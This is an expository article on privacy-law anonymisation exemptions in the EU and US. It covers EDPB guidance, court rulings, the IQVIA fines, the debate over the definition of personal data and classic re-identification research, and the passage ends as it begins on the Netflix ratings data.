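# Anonymisation exemptions and the oversight of automated analytics

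## What the anonymisation exemption is and what it switches off

Privacy laws regulate personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. They generally exclude anonymous data, which does not relate to such a person, and this exclusion is called an anonymisation exemption. A hospital appointment book that names patients is personal data, but a table of how many patients the hospital treated last year, by age group, normally is not. Whoever holds the table may keep it, sell it or feed it into a computer program without answering to a privacy regulator.

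Much automated analysis runs on data that its holders describe as anonymous, including published statistics, records without names, and models trained on either. Privacy law contains many of the rights that let outsiders find out what such an analysis does. When data count as anonymous, they fall outside the law's scope and those rights no longer apply.

### Why anonymous data are exempt

Data protection law exists to protect people, and anonymous data, in principle, cannot be traced to anyone. Lawmakers also wanted research and statistics to run freely, and the preamble to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, names both as uses of anonymous information that the law does not cover. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, also accepts this exemption in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*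 (2026), released for consultation in July 2026. Because anonymous data allow what the EDPB calls "greater freedom of use", it matters a great deal that organisations anonymise them properly.

The exemption's other purpose is to reward anonymisation. Removing identities costs money and makes data less useful, so organisations would have little reason to do it if they kept the same duties afterwards. The GDPR also contains smaller rewards. Organisations generally may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than they need them, and they can comply by anonymising the data and deleting the originals. According to the EDPB, a company that does both immediately also has a better case for using the data without consent. The weakness of so large a reward as the exemption is that organisations usually decide for themselves that their data are anonymous and therefore qualify.

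### The rule in Europe and the United States

The exemption follows from the scope of the GDPR, though no article grants it outright. Under Article 2(1), the regulation applies to the processing of personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name, a number, a location or a combination of physical, economic or social traits can identify someone. Recital 26, in the explanatory preamble, states that the principles of data protection therefore do not apply to anonymous information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the holder of the data or by anyone else, a test that European courts and regulators have since had to work out in detail. The GDPR still covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but someone can link the codes back to people.

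In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which data could fall outside the law even if someone could use them to identify a person. The member states' governments disagreed and announced their own negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had kept the existing definition and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

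The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR and deals with health records separately. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. The rule provides two ways to turn a patient's record into one that it no longer protects, set out in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The US health department (HHS) calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

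Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must delete 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers, device serial numbers, IP addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital may keep only the year from a date, and must group ages above 89 as 90 or older. It may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient.

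Expert Determination replaces the list with a judgement. Someone with statistical training must conclude, and document why, the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, even using other information reasonably available to them. The law firm Hunton notes in *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* that HHS has never put a number on "very small".

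European and American rules can classify the same file differently. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to each de-identified record so it can find the patient again, provided the code is not derived from the patient's details and the hospital does not share the key. In Europe that file would be pseudonymised and would still be personal data, at least for the hospital. Oddly, HIPAA lets a hospital share a "limited data set", which can keep exact dates and full ZIP codes, only if the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone, but requires no such agreement for a file that has been through Safe Harbor. California's consumer privacy law also excludes "deidentified" and "aggregate" consumer information from its definition of personal information, though it attaches conditions to deidentified data.

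### The duties that lapse

The European Union's regulation puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not outweigh (Article 6). It must tell people who it is, what the data are for and how long it will keep them. If it makes significant decisions by automated means, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Articles 13 and 14). People may ask for much the same information later, along with a copy of their data (Article 15). They may also object to processing based on a legitimate interest or a public task, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue (Article 21).

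Other duties apply more directly to automated analysis. A controller must write an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk (Article 35). The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards. Systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people always requires one if it is the basis for decisions that significantly affect them. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by machine alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 58 allows the regulator to demand information from a controller, audit it, enter its premises, examine its equipment and, if necessary, ban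 the processing.

None of this applies to anonymous data. The regulator's inspection powers under Article 58 apply to controllers and to processors, the contractors that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. A firm that holds only anonymous data is neither, so the regulator cannot use those powers to inspect it, a consequence that is easy to overlook.

The GDPR still applies to the act of anonymising personal data, because that is itself a form of processing. The EDPB concludes that an organisation needs a legal ground for it, must tell people that it will turn their data into anonymous data that the GDPR does not cover, and should keep a record of the method and of the tests it ran on the result. A regulator who doubts an organisation's claim that the data are anonymous can start with that record, but nobody has to approve the claim in advance. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination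 rules and the newer AI laws, may still apply to the analysis if their own conditions are met.

### Where the law stops and starts again

Several parties usually handle an automated analysis between the original records and the decision. The table shows an invented example of this process in five stages.

| Stage | Example | Does the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A hospital's appointment book, with names | Yes, in full |
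| Anonymised release or aggregate | The share of appointments that patients missed, by age band, district and weekday | No, if the figures are truly anonymous |
| Model | A formula that a software firm fits to those figures | No, if nobody can trace the figures or the formula to patients |
| Score | A clinic enters a new patient's details and gets a 40% chance of a missed appointment | Yes, for the clinic |
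| Decision | The clinic books a second patient into the same slot | Yes, but Article 22 applies only if no human takes part and the effect is significant |

The exit at the second stage can be reversed. Re-identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available, and the EDPB holds that data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. A firm that received an anonymous file in good faith may therefore become a controller years later without having done anything to the file.

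Data protection law applies again when the clinic produces a score, this time because the score is a statement about a named patient and is therefore personal data. The figures behind it may still be anonymous. The patient can ask the clinic for the score, but it is doubtful that they will learn much more. The software firm chose which groups to compare, which outcome to predict and how much error to tolerate while it was working with anonymised data, when it did not have to notify anyone, give anyone access or carry out an impact assessment. The clinic must show that its own processing is fair and accurate, which gives it a reason to demand documents from the firm, but whether it gets them depends on their contract.

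Sometimes no individual is scored. Suppose the health authority uses the same table to decide to close the Friday session in the district with the most missed appointments. Patients there lose a session because of the figures, but nobody has processed a statement about any one of them. According to the EDPB, information can "relate" to people through its effect on them, but it becomes personal data only if those people are also identifiable. Data protection law may therefore never apply again in this case.

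Recital 162, in the GDPR's preamble, comes close to covering this stage. The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for organisations that process personal data for statistical purposes. Under the recital, a purpose counts as statistical only if the result is aggregate data and nobody uses it to support decisions about a particular person. That condition would rule out the clinic's score if the hospital had relied on the statistical rules to make the table and if the condition still applied to the table's next owner. Recital 26 contains no such condition, so once the figures are anonymous, they fall outside the regulation however anyone later uses them.

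### Inference about one person and about a group

Whether the data in the middle of the pipeline is anonymous depends on what someone could do with it. Re-identification means working out whom a supposedly anonymous record describes. In an example from the EDPB, the company behind a mobile app removes the direct identifiers from its users' location histories. One history shows a user spending every weeknight in the same residential building and every working day in the same commercial one, and a neighbour would need little more information to identify the user. Linkage means matching records about the same person across two datasets. A table of diagnoses might give each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode but no name, while a club's membership list gives the same three details with names. If only one person in the area fits those details, matching the two records reveals whose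 diagnosis it is.

Aggregate data contain no records to match, but they can still reveal information about a person. An individual inference is a conclusion about a person that depends on that person's own record being in the data. Sometimes subtraction is enough to draw one. In another of the board's examples, a company announces that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. Its internal reports show that it has six engineers and that five of them form a team costing €480,000. The sixth therefore earns €70,000.

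A group inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from patterns in other people's data. For example, a bank studies its old loans, finds that borrowers with a certain combination of traits often fail to repay, and marks a new applicant with those traits as a high risk, although the applicant was never in the loan data.

The EDPB separates the two kinds of inference by comparing what an organisation produces from its full records with what the same procedure would produce without one person's records. If a conclusion about that person follows from the first output but not the second, it rests on their own data, and the release relates to them. If it follows equally well from both, it comes from data about people who resemble them. Without the sixth engineer's records, the published total would fall to €480,000, and the €70,000 could no longer be inferred. There are no records of the loan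 applicant to remove, so the bank's conclusion would stay the same.

Only an individual inference counts against a claim of anonymity. The bank's assessment of the applicant is personal data, but the loan records behind it can remain anonymous. The board reserves the term "meaningful" for inferences that nobody could draw from general knowledge or from data about the population at large, so the assessment does not qualify, even if it matters a great deal to the applicant.

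Still, there is a good case for drawing the line here. The board's own example is the sentence "Green is a popular colour", from which one can guess that Connor likes green. If that made the sentence Connor's personal data, every statistic would be the personal data of everyone it might describe, and rights of access and erasure would become unworkable. This argument settles what should count as personal data, but it doesn't justify leaving the bank's analysis unexamined.

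Each case therefore raises two separate questions: whether anyone can trace the data to people, and whether the analysis can affect people even if the data is untraceable. The company with six engineers could solve its tracing problem by publishing less detail. The bank might not have a tracing problem. Stronger anonymisation of its old loan records would not help the applicant, and would make it more certain that no privacy regulator could inspect how the bank found its pattern.

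## The European test for anonymous data

Recital 26 of the GDPR does not specify whose means of identification count when several organisations hold the same file and only one has the key. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has answered that question over about ten years. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 turn the court's answers into a test that organisations can apply to their own data.

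### From website logs to a failed bank

The court's first major ruling on the point came from a dispute about website logs. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German federal government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. The addresses were dynamic, meaning a visitor's internet provider could assign a new one for each connection. The government could not tell from an address who had visited, but the provider could, because it knew which customer had used which address and when.

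In its 2016 judgment in *Breyer*, the court held that data can be personal even if no single organisation has everything needed to identify someone. The IP addresses were personal data for the government if it had a legal way to get the internet provider's information. German law seemed to offer one, since a website operator could turn to the authorities after a cyberattack and they could obtain the customer's name. The court added that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

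After *Breyer*, where the holder could probably obtain the missing information, the next case concerned a holder that perhaps could not. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. In June 2019 it sent 1,104 of their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's failure on the shareholders and creditors.

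Deloitte received no names. Each comment carried a random 33-character code, which the SRB used to show that it had considered every submission, as Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution*. Only the SRB could match the codes to people. It had also merged duplicates, so Deloitte could not tell whether one person or several had made a given comment.

Five of the people affected complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU's own institutions, agreed that the SRB should have told them. The SRB replied that it had anonymised the comments, and the General Court, a lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision. On appeal, the EDPS (2025) pointed out that the law counts the controller's means of identifying someone and also those of "another person".

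In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), covers three points in the ruling. One concerns the General Court's criticism that the European Data Protection Supervisor had not examined whether the comments related to their authors through their content, purpose or effect. The Court of Justice thought this examination unnecessary, because a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and is therefore always closely linked to that person.

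The SRB did better on the second point. The court rejected the view that pseudonymised data are always personal data for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, replacing names with codes can prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the people concerned. The same file can therefore be personal data for its sender and anonymous for its recipient.

This did not help the SRB, because the complaint was about the duty to inform. An organisation owes that duty to the people whose data it collects, and the duty arises before any transfer. The court therefore considered whether the SRB itself could identify the authors when it collected their data, which it plainly could. The SRB had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone, a question the court left open.

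The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but the EDPB also applies it to the GDPR. Under the ruling, people trying to follow their data through a pipeline can learn from the sender that a recipient exists. But if the recipient truly cannot identify them, they have no right under the GDPR to ask it for a copy of the data or an explanation of what it did with the data.

A contractor's own inability to identify people does not exempt it from data protection law. The EDPB holds that when a firm processes data on another organisation's behalf, the data must be assessed from that organisation's perspective. An agency that analyses coded customer records on a retailer's instructions is therefore handling personal data, because the retailer can identify the customers. If a research institute receives coded hospital records and decides for itself what to study, the test is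 whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

### Whom the data relate to and who is identifiable

The EDPB's test begins with two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the data are anonymous for the organisation in question. The answers may differ for the next organisation in the chain, so the test must cover everyone for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous.

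Information can relate to a person through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose. The value of a house is a fact about a building, but it relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to calculate their tax. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to measure the mechanic's productivity. Information can also relate to a person through its effect, which requires a "concrete possibility" that the processing will cause that person to be treated differently. A taxi firm might collect the locations of its cars only to plan better routes, but the same data show when each driver takes a break.

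The EDPB accepts that an aggregate statistic may relate to an individual if some technique could extract information about that individual from it. This applies even if the statistic seems to describe only a group, and regardless of what its producers intended.

In the EDPB's sense, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, neither description alone identifies anyone. If only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, the two descriptions together identify that person.

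This definition matters for online analytics. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a code computed from the settings of each visitor's device, along with the pages visited, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The company uses the code to recognise the same visitor across the sites and to choose advertisements. It is processing personal data, even if it never learns who the visitor is, because it singles that person out and treats them differently.

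### Which means of identification count

Data can be anonymous even if some chance of identification remains, as long as that chance is insignificant in practice. To assess the chance, an organisation must consider how detailed the data are, who can get access to them, what additional information exists, how much time and money it would take to obtain, and what technology can do now or will foreseeably be able to do. The means of identification available to an organisation can include help from others. For example, if a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify a file but could easily hire an expert, the EDPB treats the expert's technique as one of the partner's own means.

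The people to consider may include dishonest employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals, depending on who is likely to get hold of the data. In *OC v Commission*, an earlier case about an EU press release, the Court of Justice took account of the research skills of investigative journalists because press releases are written for journalists. The EDPB also warns against the argument that nobody would want to identify the people in a dataset. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident.

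Following *Breyer*, an organisation can usually ignore means of identifying people that the law prohibits, because it can generally assume that people obey the law. The EDPB allows evidence to overturn that assumption, for example evidence that nobody enforces the prohibition or that people have broken it before in similar situations. In its example, a media company gives a public authority data that could be linked to individuals only by using the company's own files. The authority would not break into the company's servers, but criminals abroad might, since the company's security is out of date and hackers have got in before. The data are therefore anonymous for the authority but not for a criminal who intercepts them.

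A promise in a contract carries less weight than a law. Many data-sharing agreements contain a clause in which the recipient agrees not to identify anyone, but the EDPB rejects the view that such a clause makes the data anonymous. The parties can revise or ignore the contract, and the people in the data are usually not party to it. A clause may add to technical protection if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but it cannot replace it.

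The test also takes later recipients into account. Suppose a data broker cannot identify the people in a file but is reasonably likely to sell it to a company, and one cannot rule out that the company has the means to identify them. According to the EDPB, which relies on the SRB judgment, the file is then personal data for the buyer and for the transfer itself, and indirectly for the broker, even though the broker still cannot identify anyone. Without this rule, each firm in a chain could treat the file as anonymous because it could not identify anyone itself, even if it was passing the file towards a firm that could.

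Anonymous data can become personal again if techniques for identifying people improve, or if a leak exposes information that an organisation had relied on keeping secret. After such a leak, the organisation must work out whether it now holds personal data and has to report a breach to the regulator and the people affected. The EDPB expects AI agents to make both the techniques and the search for additional information cheaper. It recommends that organisations leave a safety margin and repeat their assessment periodically, though it calls this good practice and sets no timetable. Outsiders might not notice if an organisation never repeated its assessment.

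### The three criteria

The EDPB sets three technical criteria to help organisations apply the legal test, updating a set its predecessor published in 2014. A dataset that meets all three current criteria can safely be considered anonymous.

No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one individual. A record here means everything in the data known to concern the same person, even if it is spread over many rows of a table. Long records tend to fail this requirement because, although many people share a year of birth or take the same medicine, few have the same ten years of prescriptions, blood tests and diagnoses.

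Data fail the No Linkage criterion if someone can link a person's record to another dataset. Answers to an opinion survey are likely to pass if they include no demographic details, because no other file contains the same answers. Adding errors to the data may not prevent a match, because some linkage methods tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy. The EDPB notes that it is difficult to know how much would stop them.

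No Inference is the broadest of the criteria, and it applies to statistics as well as records. Data fail it if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is both specific and meaningful. A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under test, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or from data about the general population.

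The company with six engineers can fail this criterion because subtracting the team's pay in the internal report from the published total leaves the sixth engineer's €70,000. Neither document contains an individual record, and each might look harmless to the person who approved it. Whether the published total is anonymous depends on who can see the internal report. If the report is public, the total fails the criterion for everyone. If only the finance department can read the report and there is no other way to find the figure, the total fails only for people with that access.

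An organisation can apply the criteria in two ways. Under what the EDPB calls the simplified approach, it ignores differences between possible attackers and asks whether anyone could identify people from the data. Under the contextual approach, it asks what each relevant party could realistically do. The simplified approach is easier and more cautious, while the contextual approach follows the law more closely but fails if the organisation overlooks someone's capabilities.

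Failing a criterion does not automatically make the data personal. If a record is unique, the organisation must check whether its details, perhaps combined with other data, allow someone to single out the person behind it. If a record can be linked to another dataset, the organisation must apply all three criteria again to the combined information. The data count as personal only if a match leads to an identifiable person, and even then an organisation that has used the simplified approach may go on to assess whether any relevant party could really make that match.

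One of the EDPB's examples shows how much judgement this involves. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode, and it has deleted the original records. Someone who knew those three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could look up the diagnosis. The institute lists who might obtain the table: its authorised staff, people who receive it by mistake, hackers, public authorities, and anyone to whom these pass it on. Relatives would know enough to find a patient's diagnosis, but the institute considers it extremely unlikely that a leaked copy would reach them. It concludes that nobody likely to have the table would know who is in it.

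That may well be right, but it rests on the institute's own prediction about a leak that has not happened. An outsider who disagrees is at a disadvantage. The EDPB explains in a footnote that organisations may use the simplified approach to show that their data are anonymous, but third parties cannot use it to prove definitively that data are personal. To show that the institute was breaking the law, a patient would have to establish what a particular party could actually do, which depends on access controls and other datasets that the patient has probably never seen.

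### Results with and without one person's records

The hardest part of No Inference is deciding whether a conclusion about someone relies on the data. The EDPB considers it best to trace how somebody reached the conclusion. If that is impossible, for example because an opaque program produced the conclusion, the organisation can compare results with and without the person's records.

The EDPB sets this out in notation. Let D be the original dataset, and let D′ be the same dataset without anything about one person, whom it calls John Smith. Let A be the procedure that produces the data to be released, such as adding up salaries or calculating averages. The organisation runs A on both datasets to produce A(D) and A(D′), and takes some statement S about John Smith. The released data relates to John if someone can infer S from A(D) but not from A(D′).

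The table applies the comparison to the engineer's salary, a staff survey the EDPB uses elsewhere, and an invented hospital statistic. In the survey, a manager sees only how many people chose each answer, knows the whole team took part, and finds that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5.

| Conclusion about one person | With that person's record | Without it | Does it depend on the record? |
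|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth engineer earns €70,000 | €550,000 − €480,000 = €70,000 | €480,000 − €480,000 = €0, which reveals no salary | Yes |
| A team member gave a rating of 3 or less | All ratings are 3 or less, so this one must be | The other ratings leave this person's rating open | Yes |
| A patient has about a 30% chance of missing an appointment | 3,000 of 10,000 similar patients missed theirs, or 30.00% | 2,999 of 9,999 did, or 29.99% | No |

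The survey result reveals something about each member of the group it describes, because the manager could not be sure about any of them without that person's own answer. Removing one patient who missed an appointment barely changes the hospital figure, and a clinic that uses the figure to book a second patient into that person's slot would do so with or without that person's data.

In small groups the distinction is less clear. If only four patients share a set of traits and three of them missed an appointment, removing one of those three from the data lowers the group's rate of missed appointments from 75% to 67%. The EDPB asks whether the release would produce a "significantly different" belief about the person that somebody might act on, but does not say how large the difference must be. Differential privacy, which a later section covers, makes a similar comparison and sets a numerical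 limit on the difference.

The comparison excludes group inferences because a test that counted them as failures would leave hardly any useful statistic anonymous. The exclusion covers people in the dataset as well as outsiders such as the loan applicant. For example, the patient in the last row of the table has no claim over the statistic, even though they supplied one of the 10,000 records.

The comparison is also hard for an outsider to check, because it requires the original records, which only the organisation is likely to have. If the organisation has deleted them, the EDPB lets it show instead that someone could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge or from information about the population at large. Deleting the originals protects the people in them, but it also removes the best evidence of how well the data was anonymised.

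### The IQVIA database

In September 2026 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, rejected IQVIA Solutions Italy's claim that the health records of about a million people were anonymous, and fined the company €7 million (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). IQVIA Solutions Italy is part of a multinational group that analyses health data.

*Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) uses the published decision to describe how the records were collected from about 800 family doctors. The doctors belonged to an Italian scientific society and used the same practice software. IQVIA had an extra program installed that extracted patient records from that software and sent them on. In return, the doctors got their software subscription free, and IQVIA paid the vendor. The doctors' contracts required them to supply accurate data continuously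 for statistical, epidemiological and market research.

The records first entered a temporary database. Every six months IQVIA sent an extract to the scientific society for research. IQVIA also converted another stream into its own format, applied further privacy measures and loaded the result into a data warehouse. Pharmaceutical companies commissioned studies based on the warehouse data and received aggregated reports, while IQVIA kept the detailed histories.

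The warehouse had tables for demographics, diagnoses, examinations, visits and prescriptions, and the prescriptions table listed every medicine prescribed to every enrolled patient. According to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), the data also covered symptoms, vaccinations and location, and went back as far as 2001. The doctors sent no new records from 2023 onwards, but IQVIA kept using the existing ones for studies, though less than before.

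The case began with inspections in April 2025 and with a data breach report from IQVIA itself, and the Garante combined the two proceedings. IQVIA maintained that the data were anonymous. The Garante found that each patient had a code that stayed the same over time, so anyone with the database could follow that patient from year to year. Combined with the amount of detail in the data, the code made it possible to isolate individual patients and re-identify them by reasonable means. In the EDPB's terms, the data failed No Record Isolation, and this failure led to patients being identifiable.

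Some patients were even easier to identify. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* reports that the database held directly identifying details, including names, tax codes and addresses, for about 3,370 people, and also held health data for about 3,080 of them. They are a small share of a million patients, but under the EDPB's guidelines a mixed dataset counts as personal data unless the organisation handles its parts separately.

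The Garante also held that IQVIA was the controller from the moment the records were collected at the doctors' practices, because it had paid for the software and written the instructions for extracting them. IQVIA therefore could not claim that it had merely received an anonymous file from someone else. The Garante found that the company lacked a proper legal basis, had not adequately informed patients or secured the data, and had no retention periods or impact assessment. Most of these duties would not have applied if the data had been anonymous, as the company claimed.

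IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to continue. It can find a legal basis, inform the patients, carry out an impact assessment and appoint the doctors as its processors. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records themselves, with safeguards specified by the Garante. The second option follows the logic of the SRB ruling. If the doctors really anonymise the records before IQVIA receives them, the company will have no GDPR duties for its later analysis, however important the studies are. The company has reserved the right to appeal, as Quotidiano Sanità reported in *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

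The Garante had already made a similar decision in June 2023, when it ruled against another company, THIN, over data from family doctors. Mondaq's *Did I really anonymize that data* called that ruling controversial. According to Rijo, the doctors' transfers to IQVIA ended against the background of that ruling and a May 2024 Milan court judgment in a case involving THIN.

*Health data* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, announced a €5 million fine on IQVIA's French subsidiary over two databases covering tens of millions of people. About 14,000 pharmacies supplied one database, and several thousand doctors supplied the other. After the SRB ruling appeared, the company relied on it to argue that both databases were anonymous and therefore outside data protection law.

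The CNIL rejected the argument on the facts. Each patient had a unique identifier, the records were detailed, and someone could identify people by combining the records with publicly available information. The regulator also pointed out that, before the SRB ruling, the company had never disputed that the data were personal, and that it had applied for the authorisations French law requires for such databases. Those authorisations set conditions, and the CNIL found that the company had broken several. The inspections followed complaints from individuals and associations after a television programme, *Cash Investigation*, reported on the data collection.

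Both regulators rejected IQVIA's claim after inspecting the database, which suggests that the SRB ruling has not made coded health records anonymous merely because they lack names. But it took inspections to establish that these records were not anonymous. A patient who received a prescription in Milan or Lyon had little chance of discovering that a company held a coded copy of it, let alone whether the coding was enough to make it anonymous.

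### The dispute over the definition of personal data

In November 2025, while regulators were applying the SRB ruling, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the ruling into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone. The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain holders.

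The Commission presented this as a clarification of what the Court of Justice had already decided. One reasonable argument for it is that a company that holds coded records and has no way to find out whose they are cannot easily answer a request for access from one of those people, and the full set of duties may discourage it from doing useful research. A clear rule in the GDPR itself would also spare smaller organisations from working through the case law.

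The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the proposal went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data are no longer personal, because that decision determines the scope of data protection law.

Their objection is strongest on onward transfers. The proposal stays close to the SRB ruling in letting data be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but not in its sentence about later recipients. A data broker that cannot identify anyone but sells to a company that can would hold personal data under the EDPB's reading of the ruling, but probably not under the Commission's definition. If not, the broker could collect and package the file without informing anyone, and data protection duties would begin only with the buyer.

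The change would probably not have helped IQVIA, because the French and Italian regulators both found that re-identification was possible by reasonable means. It would matter more to firms in the middle of a pipeline that pass data on without needing to know who the data describe.

The member states' governments sided with the regulators on this point. A compromise draft in the Council dropped the new definition in February 2026, and the governments' October position did not restore it. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, the current definition and the court's interpretation of it apply.

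## Hospital, film and card records with the names removed

Under the European test, data can be anonymous only if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant. Most of the evidence about that chance comes from researchers who tried to identify people in files released without names. Their results started an argument, still unsettled, about how often such attempts would succeed in practice.

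### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees. It had deleted the names and addresses but left each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Governor William Weld assured the public that the deletions protected patients' privacy.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for Weld's record. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, the city where he lived. The list gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters, according to Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his ZIP code. According to the law professor Paul Ohm, whose account appears in Barth-Jones's *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical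 Information* (2012), Sweeney then sent the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions to his office.

Federal officials cited her research when they drafted the HIPAA privacy rule. It is a large part of why a hospital using Safe Harbor must delete the full birth date and the five-digit ZIP code.

### How many people are unique

Postcode area, date of birth and sex together single out so many people because there are far more combinations of birth date and sex than residents in a postcode area. If an area's 7,500 residents are spread evenly over 80 years of age, 365 birthdays and two sexes, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations. Each of the other 7,499 residents then has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given person's combination. The chance that nobody shares it is (1 − 1/58,400)^7,499, or about 88%, so about 88% of residents can be expected to be unique.

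People are not spread evenly. Barth-Jones calculates that only about 6% of the roughly one thousand 20-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, which is near Harvard and MIT, would have had a unique birth date within that group. The share also depends on the area's population, and the same calculation for an area of 35,000 people gives 55%.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans were likely to have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and full birth date. The figure fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the ZIP code estimate and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that the coarse age bands in the 1990 data caused it.

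Sweeney's counting rule probably contributed. She treated everyone in an age group as likely to be unique if the group had no more members than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24 there are 4,380 combinations, so she would have counted all the residents of that age in a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 of them as likely to be unique. If each resident were equally likely to have any of the combinations, only about 37% would be unique.

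The next table repeats the calculation for the area of 7,500 people, using less exact birth dates, and includes Golle's figures for the whole country in 2000 for comparison.

| Details known, besides the ZIP code | Combinations | Others expected to share yours | Unique, if spread evenly | Unique Americans (Golle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, year of birth | 160 | 47 | Almost nobody | 0.2% |
| Sex, year and month of birth | 1,920 | 3.9 | 2% | 4.2% |
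| Sex, full date of birth | 58,400 | 0.13 | 88% | 63.3% |

Removing the day and month of birth therefore makes people much harder to identify, as long as the file contains nothing else an outsider might know. Golle's figures in the first two rows are higher than those that assume an even spread, presumably because the country has many thinly populated ZIP codes and few very old people in any of them.

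### Hiding in a group of k

One remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a file to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, someone who knows a patient's age, sex and district will find at least five matching records and cannot tell which is the patient's. To achieve this, the holder replaces exact values with ranges, merges districts, or deletes records that remain too unusual.

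This works well for a few details but badly for many. In the area of 7,500 people, about 47 residents share any given sex and year of birth. Suppose the file also records marital status, in four equally common categories unrelated to age or sex. The group shrinks to about 12. Adding ten equally common occupations reduces it to 1.2, and adding four family sizes reduces it to 0.3. Each new attribute multiplies the number of combinations while the number of people stays the same. Real attributes are correlated, so groups of people with common traits shrink more slowly than this, but people with rare traits may be alone from the start. To restore groups of five, the holder may have to blur most of the detail that made the file useful. Barth-Jones, who defends de-identification in general, complains that k-anonymity can distort the relationships between variables without the analyst noticing.

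The method also depends on the holder's guess about which details an outsider could know, because it leaves the others unchanged. And it doesn't ensure that the sensitive information varies within a group. If all five matching patients have the same diagnosis, an outsider learns it without knowing which record belongs to whom.

### Films, phones and purchases

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings for a competition with a $1 million prize. The file covered 480,189 subscribers and 17,770 films, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and Netflix had replaced usernames with random numbers. The data contained no birth dates or postcodes, so neither Sweeney's method nor the usual remedies applied.

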